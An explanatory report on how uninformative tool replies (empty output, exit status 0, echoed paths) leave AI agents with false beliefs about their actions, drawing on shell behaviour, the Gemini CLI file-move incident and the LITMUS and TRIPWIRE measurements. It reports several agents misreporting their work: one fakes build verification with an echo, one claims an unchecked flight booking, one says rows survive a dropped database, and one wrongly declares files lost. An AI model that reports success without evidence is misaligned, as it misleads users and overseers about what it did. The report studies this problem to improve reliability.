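# Uninformative tool return values and AI agents' false beliefs about what their actions did

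## What does an AI agent learn when a tool answers "success"?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, updating databases, booking meetings and sending mail. The model itself produces only text, so it acts by writing requests to use tools, which are functions, commands or web endpoints that another program runs for it. A read tool retrieves information, such as the entries in a calendar, while a write tool changes something. After each call, the model receives text called the return value, from which it has to work out what happened.

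Write tools often return only a status code, the word "success", or nothing. The same reply can follow the intended change, a wrong change, or no change. An agent that continues without checking the result may base later steps on a file that doesn't exist, or tell its user that it made a booking when it didn't.

### One tool call

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to schedule a "Security Review" for 1 pm on March 25, with Grace and Erin as participants, on a small calendar service they had built for the experiment.

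Before the agent starts, a developer gives the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which formally describes the arguments the tool takes. The model responds to the user's request by writing a tool name, here `calendar_create_event`, and its arguments (title, start time, length and people). Nothing has happened to the calendar yet. The harness, the program around the model, then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model continues from this longer conversation with either another tool call or a final answer to the user.

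Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes this as a contract under which the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives the tool's schema and result, but never its code. A person who scheduled the same meeting by hand would see the event on the screen and whether the two names were on it. The agent sees the event only if it makes a second call, to a read tool, which engineers call a read-back. The test calendar had a read tool, so the agent could have checked the outcome with one more call.

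The rules on what a return value must contain are loose. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the fields for the result's content and for marking an error are both optional, and one sample result contains little more than the identifier of its call. OpenAI's *Function calling* leaves the format "up to you". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools on separate servers, is somewhat stricter. Under MCP's *Tools* (2026), a server that publishes a schema for its output must follow it. But publishing one is optional, and no rule requires a write tool to describe the state it leaves behind, so whoever writes the tool decides whether it does.

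### Received, finished, stored

The calendar service returned `{"accepted": true}` in both runs. In one run, the agent put the two participants' names in the field the service expected, and the service created a complete event. In the other, the agent put them in `attendees`, which the service had silently renamed to `guests`. The service ignored the unrecognized field and created an event with no participants, but the agent told its user that it had scheduled the event successfully.

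A tool's reply to a write request can mean that the request arrived, that the operation finished without raising an error, or that the data is now in a particular state, such as a calendar event existing with a one o'clock start and two named attendees. A reply that reports only arrival or an error-free finish is an acknowledgement. The status code of a web request is usually an acknowledgement, and so is the exit status of a shell command, the number it returns when it stops (0 for success). *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false return" for a call that ends with status 0 although it never performed the requested action.

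The effect of a call is the change it made, and the post-state is the condition of the object afterwards. If an agent tries to delete a calendar entry that somebody else removed a minute earlier, the post-state is what the user wanted, but the call has no effect. Users mostly care about the post-state, though the effect matters when someone asks what else changed or whether it is safe to run the call again.

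A reply of the third type can also report that the outcome is unknown. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) pairs each action with a read-only check of its postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action had its intended effect. The check returns true, false or unknown. It can return unknown because some systems take a while to show a new write in reads, so a check made too early can't establish whether the action worked.

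### Four forms of uninformative reply

A return value is uninformative if the tool would return the same value, or nearly the same, when the call had materially different effects. Whether a reply is uninformative depends on the question. `{"accepted": true}` is decent evidence that the service was running and could parse the request, but it is no evidence about whether Grace and Erin have an invitation.

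The simplest uninformative return value is empty output. Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, but Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), who built the early coding agent *SWE-agent*, found that the plain Linux shell also gave a model no feedback after an invalid edit. Their harness replaced blank output with "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output". With this message, the model at least knows that the blank isn't a connection glitch. But by their description, the harness sends the message whenever there is no output, so "successfully" is based only on that absence. For file edits, they gave better feedback by showing the model the revised lines.

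A bare status code gives an agent little more information than "success" does. It can distinguish some kinds of failure, but a 0 from a shell command doesn't show what the command changed.

Other tools return a generic message, such as "OK", "done" or "sent". The sample code in OpenAI's guide includes a stand-in function for sending email that prints its inputs and returns `{"status": "sent"}`. A comment in the code warns that it sends no message, but the guide's sample of the model's final answer includes the words "I've sent that email to Bob." The example is a demonstration and misleads nobody, but it shows how a fixed value that a programmer typed into a function can become a model's claim that an email was sent.

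The echo is harder to spot because it looks specific. The MCP project's filesystem server has a tool for moving files, whose source code appears on Glama's *move file* page. After the move, the tool replies "Successfully moved", followed by the source path, "to" and the destination path. Both paths are copied from the model's own request, so the model learns only that the operation raised no error. If the calendar service had worked this way, it could have returned "Created Security Review with Grace and Erin" for an event with nobody on it. A reply built from the saved record would have shown an empty list of participants.

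### Why the reply cannot correct a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem exact. Write W for "the action worked", F for "it did not", and R for the reply that came back. Then:

P(W | R) = P(R | W) × P(W) / [P(R | W) × P(W) + P(R | F) × P(F)]

Suppose nine in ten calls of this kind work, so P(W) is 0.9 before any reply arrives, and every call that works returns "success". If every failed call also returns "success", the formula gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so the agent has learned nothing about whether its call worked. If only 20% of failed calls return "success", the probability that the call worked rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02), or about 98%.

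Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 900 work and 100 fail. With the uninformative tool, it receives 1,000 identical replies, 100 of them misleading. With the better tool, it receives 920 success replies, 20 of them misleading, and can detect the other 80 failures because no success reply arrives. Detecting those 80 failures is most of the benefit. The difference between the tools grows over a long task. If ten writes in a row must all work, and failures are independent, ten replies from the uninformative tool leave a 35% chance that all ten writes worked, compared with about 80% for ten success replies from the better tool.

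An agent that gave a call a 90% chance of success, and still does after an uninformative reply, has reasoned correctly. It would be wrong to treat the reply as proof that the call worked. If the agent's starting estimate is too high, for example because the service has changed since the agent last used it, an uninformative reply won't correct it.

The same thing happens without a language model. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a release gate, an automatic check that decides whether a new software build may go ahead. It passed builds for about two weeks. On the run that Jeon documents, one part of the gate had executed none of its two checks and another had executed six of eight. The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so checks that never ran could not make it fail. Jeon calls the green light "a two-symbol alphabet asked to carry three states".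 The repair added a third result, "unable to determine", and counted it as a failure. The next build then failed, with the same six of eight checks executed. Jeon collected nine such cases while looking for them and did not count the systems that turned out to be fine, so the paper is good evidence for the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. It does show that a designer can change P(R | F).

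### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers ran into this problem decades before language models could call tools. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, discussed delivery receipts on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Whenever the network delivered a message to the target computer, it sent a small packet back to the sender. The packet helped control congestion but was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the target computer had acted on the message. Much could go wrong between delivery and action, so only the application that was supposed to act could send back "I did it" or "I didn't".

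The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from computer A to computer B. Even if the network guarantees that every packet arrives intact, the copy may be bad, because a disk may misread, a program may garble data while copying it between buffers, or a machine may crash halfway. The file-transfer program at B should therefore read the finished copy back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it to A for comparison with the original. Once that check exists, making the network more reliable only reduces the number of retries. The paper describes a case at MIT where programmers relied on a network that verified data on each hop between gateways. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million as it copied data internally. Source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly,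 and their owners had to compare the damaged files with old listings by hand.

For an agent, the harness and the protocol correspond to the network. An error flag set to false, or a stock sentence that the harness inserts for blank output, is roughly equivalent to an ARPANET receipt. In the calendar case, the reply came from the application that acted, but it was still consistent with both outcomes, so an acknowledgement from the application is not sufficient. The file-transfer check works because B computes its answer from what is on the disk. If an application reports success without checking the result, its report is no better than a delivery receipt.

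### What counts as a false belief

In this report, an agent has a false belief when its later text or actions assume a state that does not hold. The term refers only to the agent's behavior, not to inner experience.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights through a web browser. It clicked, waited, skipped the page snapshot that would have shown it the result, and wrote "Perfect!" It then created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told its user that the booking was complete. Nothing the agent had observed supported the reservation. The agent never checked the result, so it had no uninformative reply to misread, but the calendar entries show its false belief without requiring a theory of what happened inside the model.

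Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour is enough for belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist views, which look to internal mental representations, with dispositionalist ones, which define belief by its correspondence to behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that systems like language agents can have beliefs on a narrow form of dispositionalism. A psychofunctionalist, who takes the role of belief from an empirical theory of human cognition, may not agree that they do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets that dispute aside and examines whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its outputs. It finds that the attribution can be useful, but concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything. Applying the functional definition requires even less, only a transcript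 of the run and a check of the actual state.

False success is narrower than false belief. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of its environment. A false belief can show up much earlier, for instance when an agent tries to open a file that its previous command failed to create, and the agent may notice and fix the mistake before reporting anything. A cautious report ("the service accepted the request, but I have not checked the participants") assumes nothing false, even if the event turns out to have no participants.

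The definition does not distinguish between an agent that treated an empty reply as proof of success and one that had evidence of failure but reported success anyway. Grace and Erin miss the meeting in either case, but a more informative reply would help only the first agent.

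## Why do shell commands say so little, and what can a move or copy hide?

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that reads typed commands such as `mv` (move) and `cp` (copy) and runs them. Under a Unix convention that dates back to the 1970s, a command that succeeds usually prints nothing. After `mkdir reports` creates a folder, for example, the shell shows only a new prompt.

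### Silence as a convention

The convention had practical reasons. Many early Unix users worked at slow printing terminals, where every unnecessary line took time and used paper. Unix users also chain programs together, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. If a sorting program printed "Sorted 400 lines successfully" at the end, the next program in the chain would treat that sentence as the 401st line of data. Programs therefore write their results to one stream, called standard output, and errors and warnings to another, called standard error. If a program has nothing to report, both streams stay empty.

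A command also returns an exit status, a number from 0 to 255, where values other than 0 normally mean failure. A script can test this status. For example, `mkdir reports && mv q1.txt reports` moves the file only if `mkdir` returned 0. A nonzero status doesn't always mean failure, though. The search command `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match and 2 when something goes wrong.

All this works well for a person at a screen, who usually remembers whether the folder already existed, can see which folder the prompt is in, and can type `ls` to list the files. It also works for a script whose author wrote a test for one specific condition. An agent is worse off than either because, although it can run `ls` too, a blank reply gives it no particular reason to check.

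### How a pipeline masks a failure

A single call to a shell tool can contain several commands, but it normally returns one exit status. In a pipeline, where the symbol `|` feeds one program's output into the next, Bash (the usual shell on Linux) returns the status of the last program by default. Take this line, in which `export_db` stands for any program that dumps a database:

`export_db | gzip > backup.gz`

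Suppose `export_db` can't connect and exits immediately with status 1. The compression program `gzip` receives empty input, compresses it into a tiny but valid file, and returns 0. The whole line then returns 0, and `backup.gz` exists but contains no data. The connection error probably still reaches standard error, unless the command includes `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages.

Shortening output has the same side effect. `run_tests | tail -n 20` keeps the last twenty lines of a long test log, which is sensible when the log has to fit into a model's context. However, `tail` returns 0 whether the tests pass or fail, so the exit status won't show a failure even though the twenty lines may well show it.

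Bash has an option, `set -o pipefail`, that makes a pipeline return the status of the last program in it that failed, or 0 if none did. It catches the empty backup, but it also produces false alarms. In `list_files | head -n 5`, `head` quits after five lines, and the operating system may then kill `list_files` for writing to a closed pipe. If it does, the pipeline returns an error even though it printed the correct output.

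Like pipes, other shell syntax can hide a failure. With `a; b` the shell returns only the status of `b`, and adding `|| true` to a command makes it return 0 even if it fails. An agent can also write its own success message. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, a programmer posted the log of a coding agent whose program had failed to run because the machine had no display. The agent declared the build a success anyway, and as its "build verification" it ran an `echo` command that printed "Built successfully!", so the tool returned only the agent's own text and no evidence about the build.

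### One command, three outcomes

Even an accurate exit status can leave it unclear what a single command did. The effect of `mv a b` depends on what `b` was beforehand, which the command line doesn't show. The same is true of `cp -r`, which copies a folder and everything inside it.

| Before the call | Result of `mv a b`, if `a` is a file | Result of `cp -r a b`, if `a` is a folder |
|---|---|---|
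| `b` is a folder | The file is at `b/a` | The copy is at `b/a` |
| `b` does not exist | The file has the new name `b` | `b` itself is the copy |
| `b` is a file | The file has the name `b`, and the old `b` is gone | Error message, nonzero status |

Five of the six results can occur with no output and exit status 0. A harness that replaces empty output with a fixed message, as SWE-agent's does, would return the same message for all five.

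`cp -r` prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent may retry a copy that already worked and get a different result. If `b` doesn't exist, `cp -r a b` makes `b` a copy of `a`. Running the same line again puts a second copy inside the first, at `b/a`, because `b` is now a folder. A third run copies into `b/a` again, overwriting files that have the same names and leaving any others in place.

Moving files one at a time can be worse. Suppose an agent tries to put three files into a folder `project` that doesn't exist by running `mv one.txt project`, then `mv two.txt project`, then `mv three.txt project`. The first call renames `one.txt` to `project`. The second replaces that file with `two.txt`, and the third replaces it with `three.txt`. Each call returns 0, but only the third file survives. If the agent had named all three files in one command, `mv` would have failed, because moving several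 files requires an existing destination folder. Commenters in the frontpage thread tried both versions on Linux with a missing target. Moving several files gave "No such file or directory", while moving one file gave status 0.

People often set up an alias so that typing `mv` runs `mv -i`, which prompts before overwriting a file. An agent may not have that protection. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, runs shell commands on Linux and macOS with `bash -c`, according to its documentation page *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, and bash doesn't expand aliases by default when started that way. If a command does prompt, it may skip its action because nobody answers.

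### What the options change

A trailing slash on the destination removes some of the ambiguity. `mv one.txt project/` fails with an error if `project` doesn't exist, because the slash marks the name as a folder's. One commenter in the thread had trained himself always to type it. But when `a` is a folder and `b` doesn't exist, `mv a b/` on Linux still renames `a` to `b`. A trailing slash on the source can also change the result. If `b` exists, `cp -R a/ b` copies the contents of `a` into `b` with the macOS version of `cp`, while the GNU version, standard on most Linux systems, copies the folder itself to `b/a`.

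GNU `mv` and `cp` also have two options that let an agent specify how to treat the destination. With `-t b`, the command puts items inside the folder `b`, and fails if that folder doesn't exist. With `-T`, it treats `b` as the exact final name, so `cp -rT a b` gives the same layout however many times an agent runs it.

The no-overwrite option, `-n`, saves the old `b`, but the command may then have moved nothing. GNU versions have differed on whether such a skip counts as a failure, so on some machines `mv -n` returns 0 even when it has skipped the move. `--backup` is often safer, because it performs the move and keeps the old file under another name.

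Verbose mode, `-v`, supplies only some of the missing information. If `b` was a folder, GNU `mv -v a b` prints `renamed 'a' -> 'b/a'`, which shows that `a` went inside it. But it prints `renamed 'a' -> 'b'` both when the name `b` was free and when the move overwrote an existing file. It also prints paths as the caller typed them, so a destination that began with `..` (the parent of the current folder) stays relative, and the output doesn't correct a reader who is wrong about the current folder.

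The move command in PowerShell, Microsoft's newer shell for Windows, also returns no output by default, according to its manual page, *Move-Item*. The `-PassThru` option makes it return an object that represents the moved item, which is closer to what an agent needs from a move tool.

`mkdir` is more informative than `mv`, because its success means that a folder now exists at that path. Plain `mkdir` fails if the folder already existed. `mkdir -p` returns 0 in either case, so its success doesn't show whether the command changed anything. It also creates any missing parent folders, so a typo early in the path creates a whole new tree of folders. Neither form prints the absolute path that a relative path resolved to.

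### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, an agent assumed that a `mkdir` command had worked, and the result made international news. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI on a folder of experiments he had made with Claude Code, a competing agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, citing a Mashable report, describes him as a "curious product manager" rather than a developer. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project".

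WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the agent recognized it couldn't rename the folder it was running in, and proposed making a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which should have created the folder on Gupta's desktop, one level up. It treated the command as successful and ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the wildcard `*` matches every file name. Some subfolders stayed behind, and the agent moved those separately.

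Gupta looked at his desktop and found no new folder. He asked the agent to undo the move, but it couldn't find the files. It wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". It said that the `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", that it had misread the later moves as successful, and that those moves had sent the files to an unknown location. It then declared the data lost.

Gupta argued in a published analysis that `mkdir` had failed, so the destination didn't exist, and that on Windows, moving a file to a missing folder renames the file instead. On his account, each file took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. This is the three-file accident described above, and the press repeated his explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the event to July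 21 and records Gupta's report that the agent had permanently deleted his files. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) lists irreversible data loss.

The files appear to have survived. The last comment in the frontpage thread quotes a later message by Gupta on GitHub, where he had filed his bug report. "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search," he wrote, and he apologized for the alarm. The quotation is second-hand, but Gupta had nothing to gain from the admission, and it fits the technical evidence much better than his first explanation did. The AI Incident Database's entry doesn't mention this later message.

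We can be confident only that the agent ran a `mkdir` and some moves, that the files left the project folder, and that the new folder was not on the desktop. The model guessed that `mkdir` had failed, and Gupta adopted that guess. Gupta inferred the overwriting, and he had warned his readers that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

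### Does Windows "move" behave that way?

Gupta cited Microsoft's documentation for his claim about missing folders, but two readers pointed out at the time that Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't contain it. According to the page, `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file by default, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands). This counts against him but doesn't settle the matter, because an agent's harness might run commands from a batch script.

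The Windows `move` command renames a file when the target is not an existing folder, according to tldr's *move*, a community-written summary of the command. The exit code doesn't show which happened, since SS64's *MOVE*, a reference page for Windows commands, lists 0 for both moved and renamed files. JP Software, which sells a replacement for the Windows shell, warns that its own `MOVE` can treat a mistyped folder name as a file name. Its `/D` option checks whether the destination is a folder and offers to create it if not.

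The explanation fails for wildcard moves. Two commenters in the thread, layer8 and Ukv, reported that `move *` stops with "Cannot move multiple files to a single file" when the destination folder is missing. A third, llm_nerd, insisted that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. They can't all be right about the same command in the same conditions, but the files survive on both accounts. Ukv added that if the moves had overwritten each other, the last file should still have been on the desktop under the folder's name, and it wasn't there.

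PowerShell gives yet another result. According to Microsoft, when `Move-Item` is used to move several text files to a missing folder, it gives the first file the folder's name, then displays an error because that name already exists. A user in a PowerShell forum thread, *Script to copy and move files*, got the same result in a test, even with a trailing backslash on the destination. The user thought that adding `-Force` would make each file replace the last, which would produce the loss Gupta described, but nobody reported that the agent had used `-Force`. The programmer who asked *Why does Move-Item into a new directory implode the first directory?* found that if the first item is a folder, it becomes the destination, so its contents end up mixed with everything moved after it.

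It isn't certain which shell the agent used. Google's newer documentation describes Gemini CLI as running PowerShell on Windows, while another version describes it as running `cmd.exe`, the older Windows command prompt. Neither version can be matched to the July 2025 build. The leftover subfolders suggest `cmd.exe`, because a wildcard move there takes only files, while in PowerShell it also takes folders.

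Ukv guessed that `mkdir` had created the folder, but in the wrong place. If the harness reached the project through a link stored elsewhere, `*` would match the right files while `..` would lead to the link's parent folder. Another commenter, daxfohl, could think of no way for a move to become a deletion and suggested looking in the root folder, which is where Gupta says he found the files. Exactly how they got there remains unknown. Still, a successful move to the wrong place explains why the files survived, while a failed `mkdir` followed by overwriting does not.

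### Was the tool or the agent at fault?

If `mkdir` failed, the agent seems to be at fault. Google's documentation says the shell tool returns standard output, standard error and the exit code, among other values, and advises checking them to find out whether a command succeeded. A failing `mkdir` normally prints an error and returns a nonzero code, so an agent that received both and carried on ignored good evidence. People have long made the same mistake in scripts. A Slashdot reader gave the classic example of a script that goes to the top of the disk, tries to enter a folder that doesn't exist, and then deletes everything in its current folder, which is still the top of the disk.

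The harness could also have failed to pass the evidence to the model. The documentation describes what later versions are meant to return, which doesn't establish much about what the model received in July 2025. One programmer in the frontpage thread had seen coding tools that didn't show the model whether a terminal command had failed, and others that shortened the output so much that it was useless.

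It is more likely that `mkdir` succeeded in the wrong place. In that case, every value on Google's list could have been correct and still not helped. The exit code would have been 0 and the error stream empty, because the command had run without an error. Only the directory in which the command ran might have exposed the problem, and only if the tool returned it as a full path.

According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's remedy was a "read-after-write" check, in which the agent should have checked that the folder existed after running `mkdir`. That would have caught a failed `mkdir`, but it might not have caught one that created the folder in the wrong place. A test for `..\anuraag_xyz project`, run from the same shell, would have resolved `..` to the same wrong location and found the folder there. A listing from the Windows `dir` command would have worked better than a yes-or-no test because it prints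 the full path at the top, which the agent needed.

The design of the harness made any check harder. The agent told Gupta that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder, yet its shell commands had just moved files out of that folder. When a harness lets an agent write to places it can't read, the agent can't read back the result in the cases where a mistake is hardest to notice. One commenter blamed Gupta, since users are supposed to keep such agents inside the project directory, but Google could have prevented this mismatch by blocking the move or allowing the search.

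The agent's confession that the data was lost was a separate error, whatever had happened to the files. It knew only that they weren't in the project folder and that it couldn't look anywhere else, so they could have been in the wrong folder, under the wrong name, or gone. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail* noticed at the time that the agent's account didn't make sense, because moving files to a folder that doesn't exist should give an error and leave the files alone. The agent first believed wrongly that the files were safely in the new folder, then believed wrongly that it had destroyed them. The second belief did more harm. Gupta wrote that the agent's answers, and the later analyses by Gemini and Claude, "really sent me down a bad rabbit hole", while his files were at the top of the C: drive.

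## How often does a command report success without having acted?

A false return occurs when a command returns 0 without having acted. Yang and colleagues measured one cause, in which an agent runs a command that prompts for a reply before acting and nobody is there to answer. For example, `rm -i` prompts before it deletes each file. What the command does next depends on what the harness has connected to its standard input, the channel through which a program reads typed replies.

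### A question with nobody to answer it

A harness can close a program's input, for example by connecting it to `/dev/null` on Linux. According to the manual page *null(4)*, reading this special file always returns "end of file", which means that no more input will come. A program that needs a reply then often falls back on a default. If the harness instead keeps the input open, either as a pipe that nothing writes to or as a pseudo-terminal (a software imitation of a terminal) where nobody types, the program waits until something stops it.

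According to the manual page for GNU `rm`, `rm -i` will "silently skip the file without failing" if the answer is anything other than yes. End of file doesn't count as yes, so the file stays and the command returns 0. This makes sense when a person typed "n", because declining to delete a file is not an error, but the exit status is the same when nobody answered. The question may still appear in the output, which gives a model a clue that the file wasn't deleted.

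According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code applies the aliases from a user's startup file to every Bash command. If a user has aliased `rm` to `rm -i`, the agent's `rm old.log` would run as `rm -i old.log`, which could leave the file in place and return 0.

`docker system prune` deletes unused containers, networks and images. Docker's documentation shows that the command prints a warning and asks "Are you sure you want to continue? [y/N]" before deleting anything. If its input is closed, it removes nothing and returns 0. Docker's developers seem to regard a cancelled prune as a normal ending. One of their tests, in Debian's copy of *cli_test.go*, requires commands such as `docker volume prune` to exit with 0 when a user interrupts them with a signal at the prompt, but it doesn't cover closed input.

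`ssh-keygen` creates a key for logging in to other computers and asks for a passphrase to protect it. If its input is closed, the program still writes the key, but with an empty passphrase, which means no passphrase according to OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen* manual page. This isn't a false return, because the key exists, but anyone who copies the file can use the key.

All three programs have an option that avoids the question (`rm -f`, `docker system prune --force` and `ssh-keygen -N`), but an agent must expect the question to know to use the option. Yang and colleagues tested whether software could predict which commands would wait for input. Their best predictor, the language model Qwen2.5-32B, reached an average precision of 0.477 for waits on an open pipe and 0.395 for waits at a terminal. A score of 1 would mean that it ranked every waiting command above all the others. Qwen2.5-32B is a fairly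 small model from 2024, so current models may well do better.

### The LITMUS catalog

Yang and colleagues built LITMUS to find out what programs do when nobody responds to them. It is a catalog of 158 ways of invoking 77 programs so that they open a prompt, an editor or a pager (a viewer that shows long text one screen at a time). They ran 123 of these invocations on Ubuntu Linux, 33 on Windows and 2 in Windows' Linux subsystem. They tested each one three times with closed input, three times with an open pipe and, where possible, three times with an unattended terminal, and stopped any program still running after eight seconds. They then checked separately whether the requested action had happened, regardless of what the program had printed or returned.

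| Outcome | Closed input (156) | Open pipe (157) | Unattended terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still waiting when stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Failed with a nonzero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned 0 without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the usual confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finished normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |

The totals differ mainly because the Windows invocations had no terminal version.

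With closed input, about half of the invocations failed with a nonzero status. If the action can't go ahead, this is the best outcome for an agent, because it can see that something went wrong. The 18 false returns are 11.5% of all 156 invocations, but an agent that has just received a 0 should use the rate among the 61 invocations that neither failed nor hung, which is about 30%.

The results are worse when broken down by type of question. Pagers and interpreters (programs such as Python that run code as the user types it) account for 30 of the 31 invocations that finished normally, since a pager without a reader can print its text and exit. The other five types are confirmations, credentials, editors, menus and setup wizards. Of the 30 invocations of these types that ended without an error or a hang, 17 had skipped the action, 12 had gone ahead without asking, and only one had finished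 normally. Confirmations produced ten of the 18 false returns, and menus produced another five.

The 12 unconfirmed actions can do more damage than the skipped ones. In one task from TRIPWIRE, the group's benchmark for agents, a database migration script asked for confirmation, read end of file instead of an answer, dropped the database and returned 0. The agent then reported that the rows "are still present".

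In an unattended terminal, none of the 125 invocations produced a false return, but 123 hung. A hang ends in a timeout, so the agent at least learns that the command didn't finish. The agent can't tell why, because a slow build can also time out.

### How eight harnesses connect the input

Yang and colleagues then tested how eight widely used harnesses launch commands on Linux. They connected each harness to a scripted server instead of a real model, so the results depend only on the harness. The table shows how each one behaves when a user starts it from a terminal.

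| Harness | Command's input | When a command runs too long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | Moves it to the background after 120 s |
| Codex CLI | Closed | Returns to the model after 10 s |
| Gemini CLI | Its own terminal | Stops it after 300 s without output |
| OpenCode | Closed | Stops it after 120 s |
| mini-SWE-agent | The user's terminal | Stops it after 30 s |
| Goose | Closed, but with access to the user's terminal | No limit |
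| Aider | Its own terminal | No limit |
| Terminus 2 | A terminal that stays open between commands | No limit |

When no terminal is attached, as when a script or server starts the agent, every harness except Terminus 2 closes an ordinary command's input. The researchers tested 12 invocations that prompt for input in each harness. With input closed, these either failed or returned 0 without waiting for an answer. The same command can therefore wait for an answer on a developer's laptop but skip its action in an automated run.

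The input connection can vary even within one harness. Claude Code normally closes a command's input, but it leaves an open pipe when the command contains a here-document, which is a block of text inside the command. In the production logs the researchers studied, 18.5% of the 34,891 Bash calls contained one. Claude Code also sets git's editor to `true`, a program that does nothing and returns 0. When `git rebase -i` opens its list of planned changes for editing, the editor therefore exits immediately, and git carries out the plan before anyone has looked at it.

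Other designs have their own drawbacks. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) automatically answers yes to prompts from known package-manager commands, such as `npm init`, and kills any command that prints nothing for 60 seconds. The automatic yes prevents skipped actions but also approves prompts that nobody has read, and the time limit can kill a long computation that prints no output. According to Google, an optional setting in Gemini CLI lets a user press Tab and type an answer into the running command. This solves the problem only while the user is watching.

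Anthropic's *Bash tool* warns developers who write their own harness that a command waiting for input "blocks the session forever" and recommends a deadline for every command. The sample error message, "command did not finish within 30 seconds", doesn't mention input. Claude Code's message about moving a command to the background is better because it gives the time limit, a task number and the file receiving the output.

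A command can also hang without displaying a prompt. In the bug report *Agent shell hangs on rg invocations without an explicit path*, a user of the coding tool Cursor traced a hang to the search program `rg`. When run without a path, `rg` searches the current folder if its input is a terminal, and otherwise reads text from its input. Cursor had connected the input to a channel that stayed open but carried no data, so `rg` waited indefinitely on a search that should have taken seconds.

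Some harnesses also end commands without notifying the agent. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a Claude Code sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts) launched a 150-second program in the background. The program died after two to six seconds, when the sub-agent finished. Anthropic's documentation mentions this behavior for some sub-agents, but the harness sent no notice that the program had ended. When Codex CLI ran without a user interface on Windows, it killed a 100-second program after 10 to 14 seconds, and the agent then said that the program was "still running".

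### What logs of real use show

The production logs came from six developers who build a commercial document-review agent. Over three months, their Claude Code sessions made 91,469 tool calls, 52,953 of them to a shell. The harness ended only 81 of the shell calls at a time limit. Two people classified these timeouts independently and agreed that 27 were loops the agent had written to wait for a build, a test pipeline or the output of a background task. The agents also issued 2,910 commands, equal to about 5% of the shell calls, only to check whether a process was still alive, which a person would have seen on the screen.

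These logs can't show how many false returns occurred. Claude Code usually closes a command's input, so a command that asks a question rarely times out waiting for an answer, and a skipped action is logged with the same exit code, 0, as a completed one. Counting false returns would require checking the actual files or services after each call, as in LITMUS.

In 89,047 public trajectories (recorded runs of agents on coding and terminal benchmarks), Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls that waited for input. In 339 of these, the tool Corepack was waiting for permission to download the package manager pnpm. In another 127, Git was waiting for a password, a user name, approval of an unfamiliar server or a keypress in a pager.

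To see what closed input would have done, the researchers reran the commands behind 123 distinct waits from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 in their original containers. Seventy of them waited again. When the researchers closed the input, all 70 ended and 41 returned 0, but 12 of those 41 had not done their work. Six of the 41 printed a failure message but returned 0 because a pipeline masked the failing program's status.

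So 12 of the 70 commands that had waited for input, about one in six, gave false returns when input was closed. These commands came from agents' own attempts at tasks, so they are more realistic than commands from a catalog, but the sample is small. It also omits the most worrying case, because none of the 28 tasks required the agent to answer a confirmation question before it could take the required action.

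### Why 11.5% is not a general rate

LITMUS contains only commands that prompt for input. Most shell commands that agents run, such as listing a folder or running tests, don't prompt, so the share of all shell commands that falsely report success because of a prompt must be far below 11.5%. The catalog also counts each invocation once, regardless of how often agents run it.

Nobody has directly measured the rate in everyday use, but the public trajectories allow a rough estimate. Two of the three collections together hold about 2.4 million shell calls. If closed input had turned one in six of the 1,345 waits into a false return, there would have been about 230, or roughly one in 10,000 calls. The true figure could be considerably higher, because many harnesses in these collections already closed the input, so unanswered prompts there never produced a wait to count. Work on live databases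 and servers probably also involves more confirmations than benchmark tasks do.

A shell call can also go wrong without an error if the command changes on its way from the model to the program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed 47,828 shell calls from Windows sessions and found that 1,199 (2.5%) had changed in this way. Claude Code's launch method, for instance, merged pairs of backslashes. In 535 of the 663 changed calls that ran before the researchers installed a repair, the wrong action went ahead with no reported error. On Linux, the problem didn't arise in harnesses that passed the command directly to the shell as an argument.

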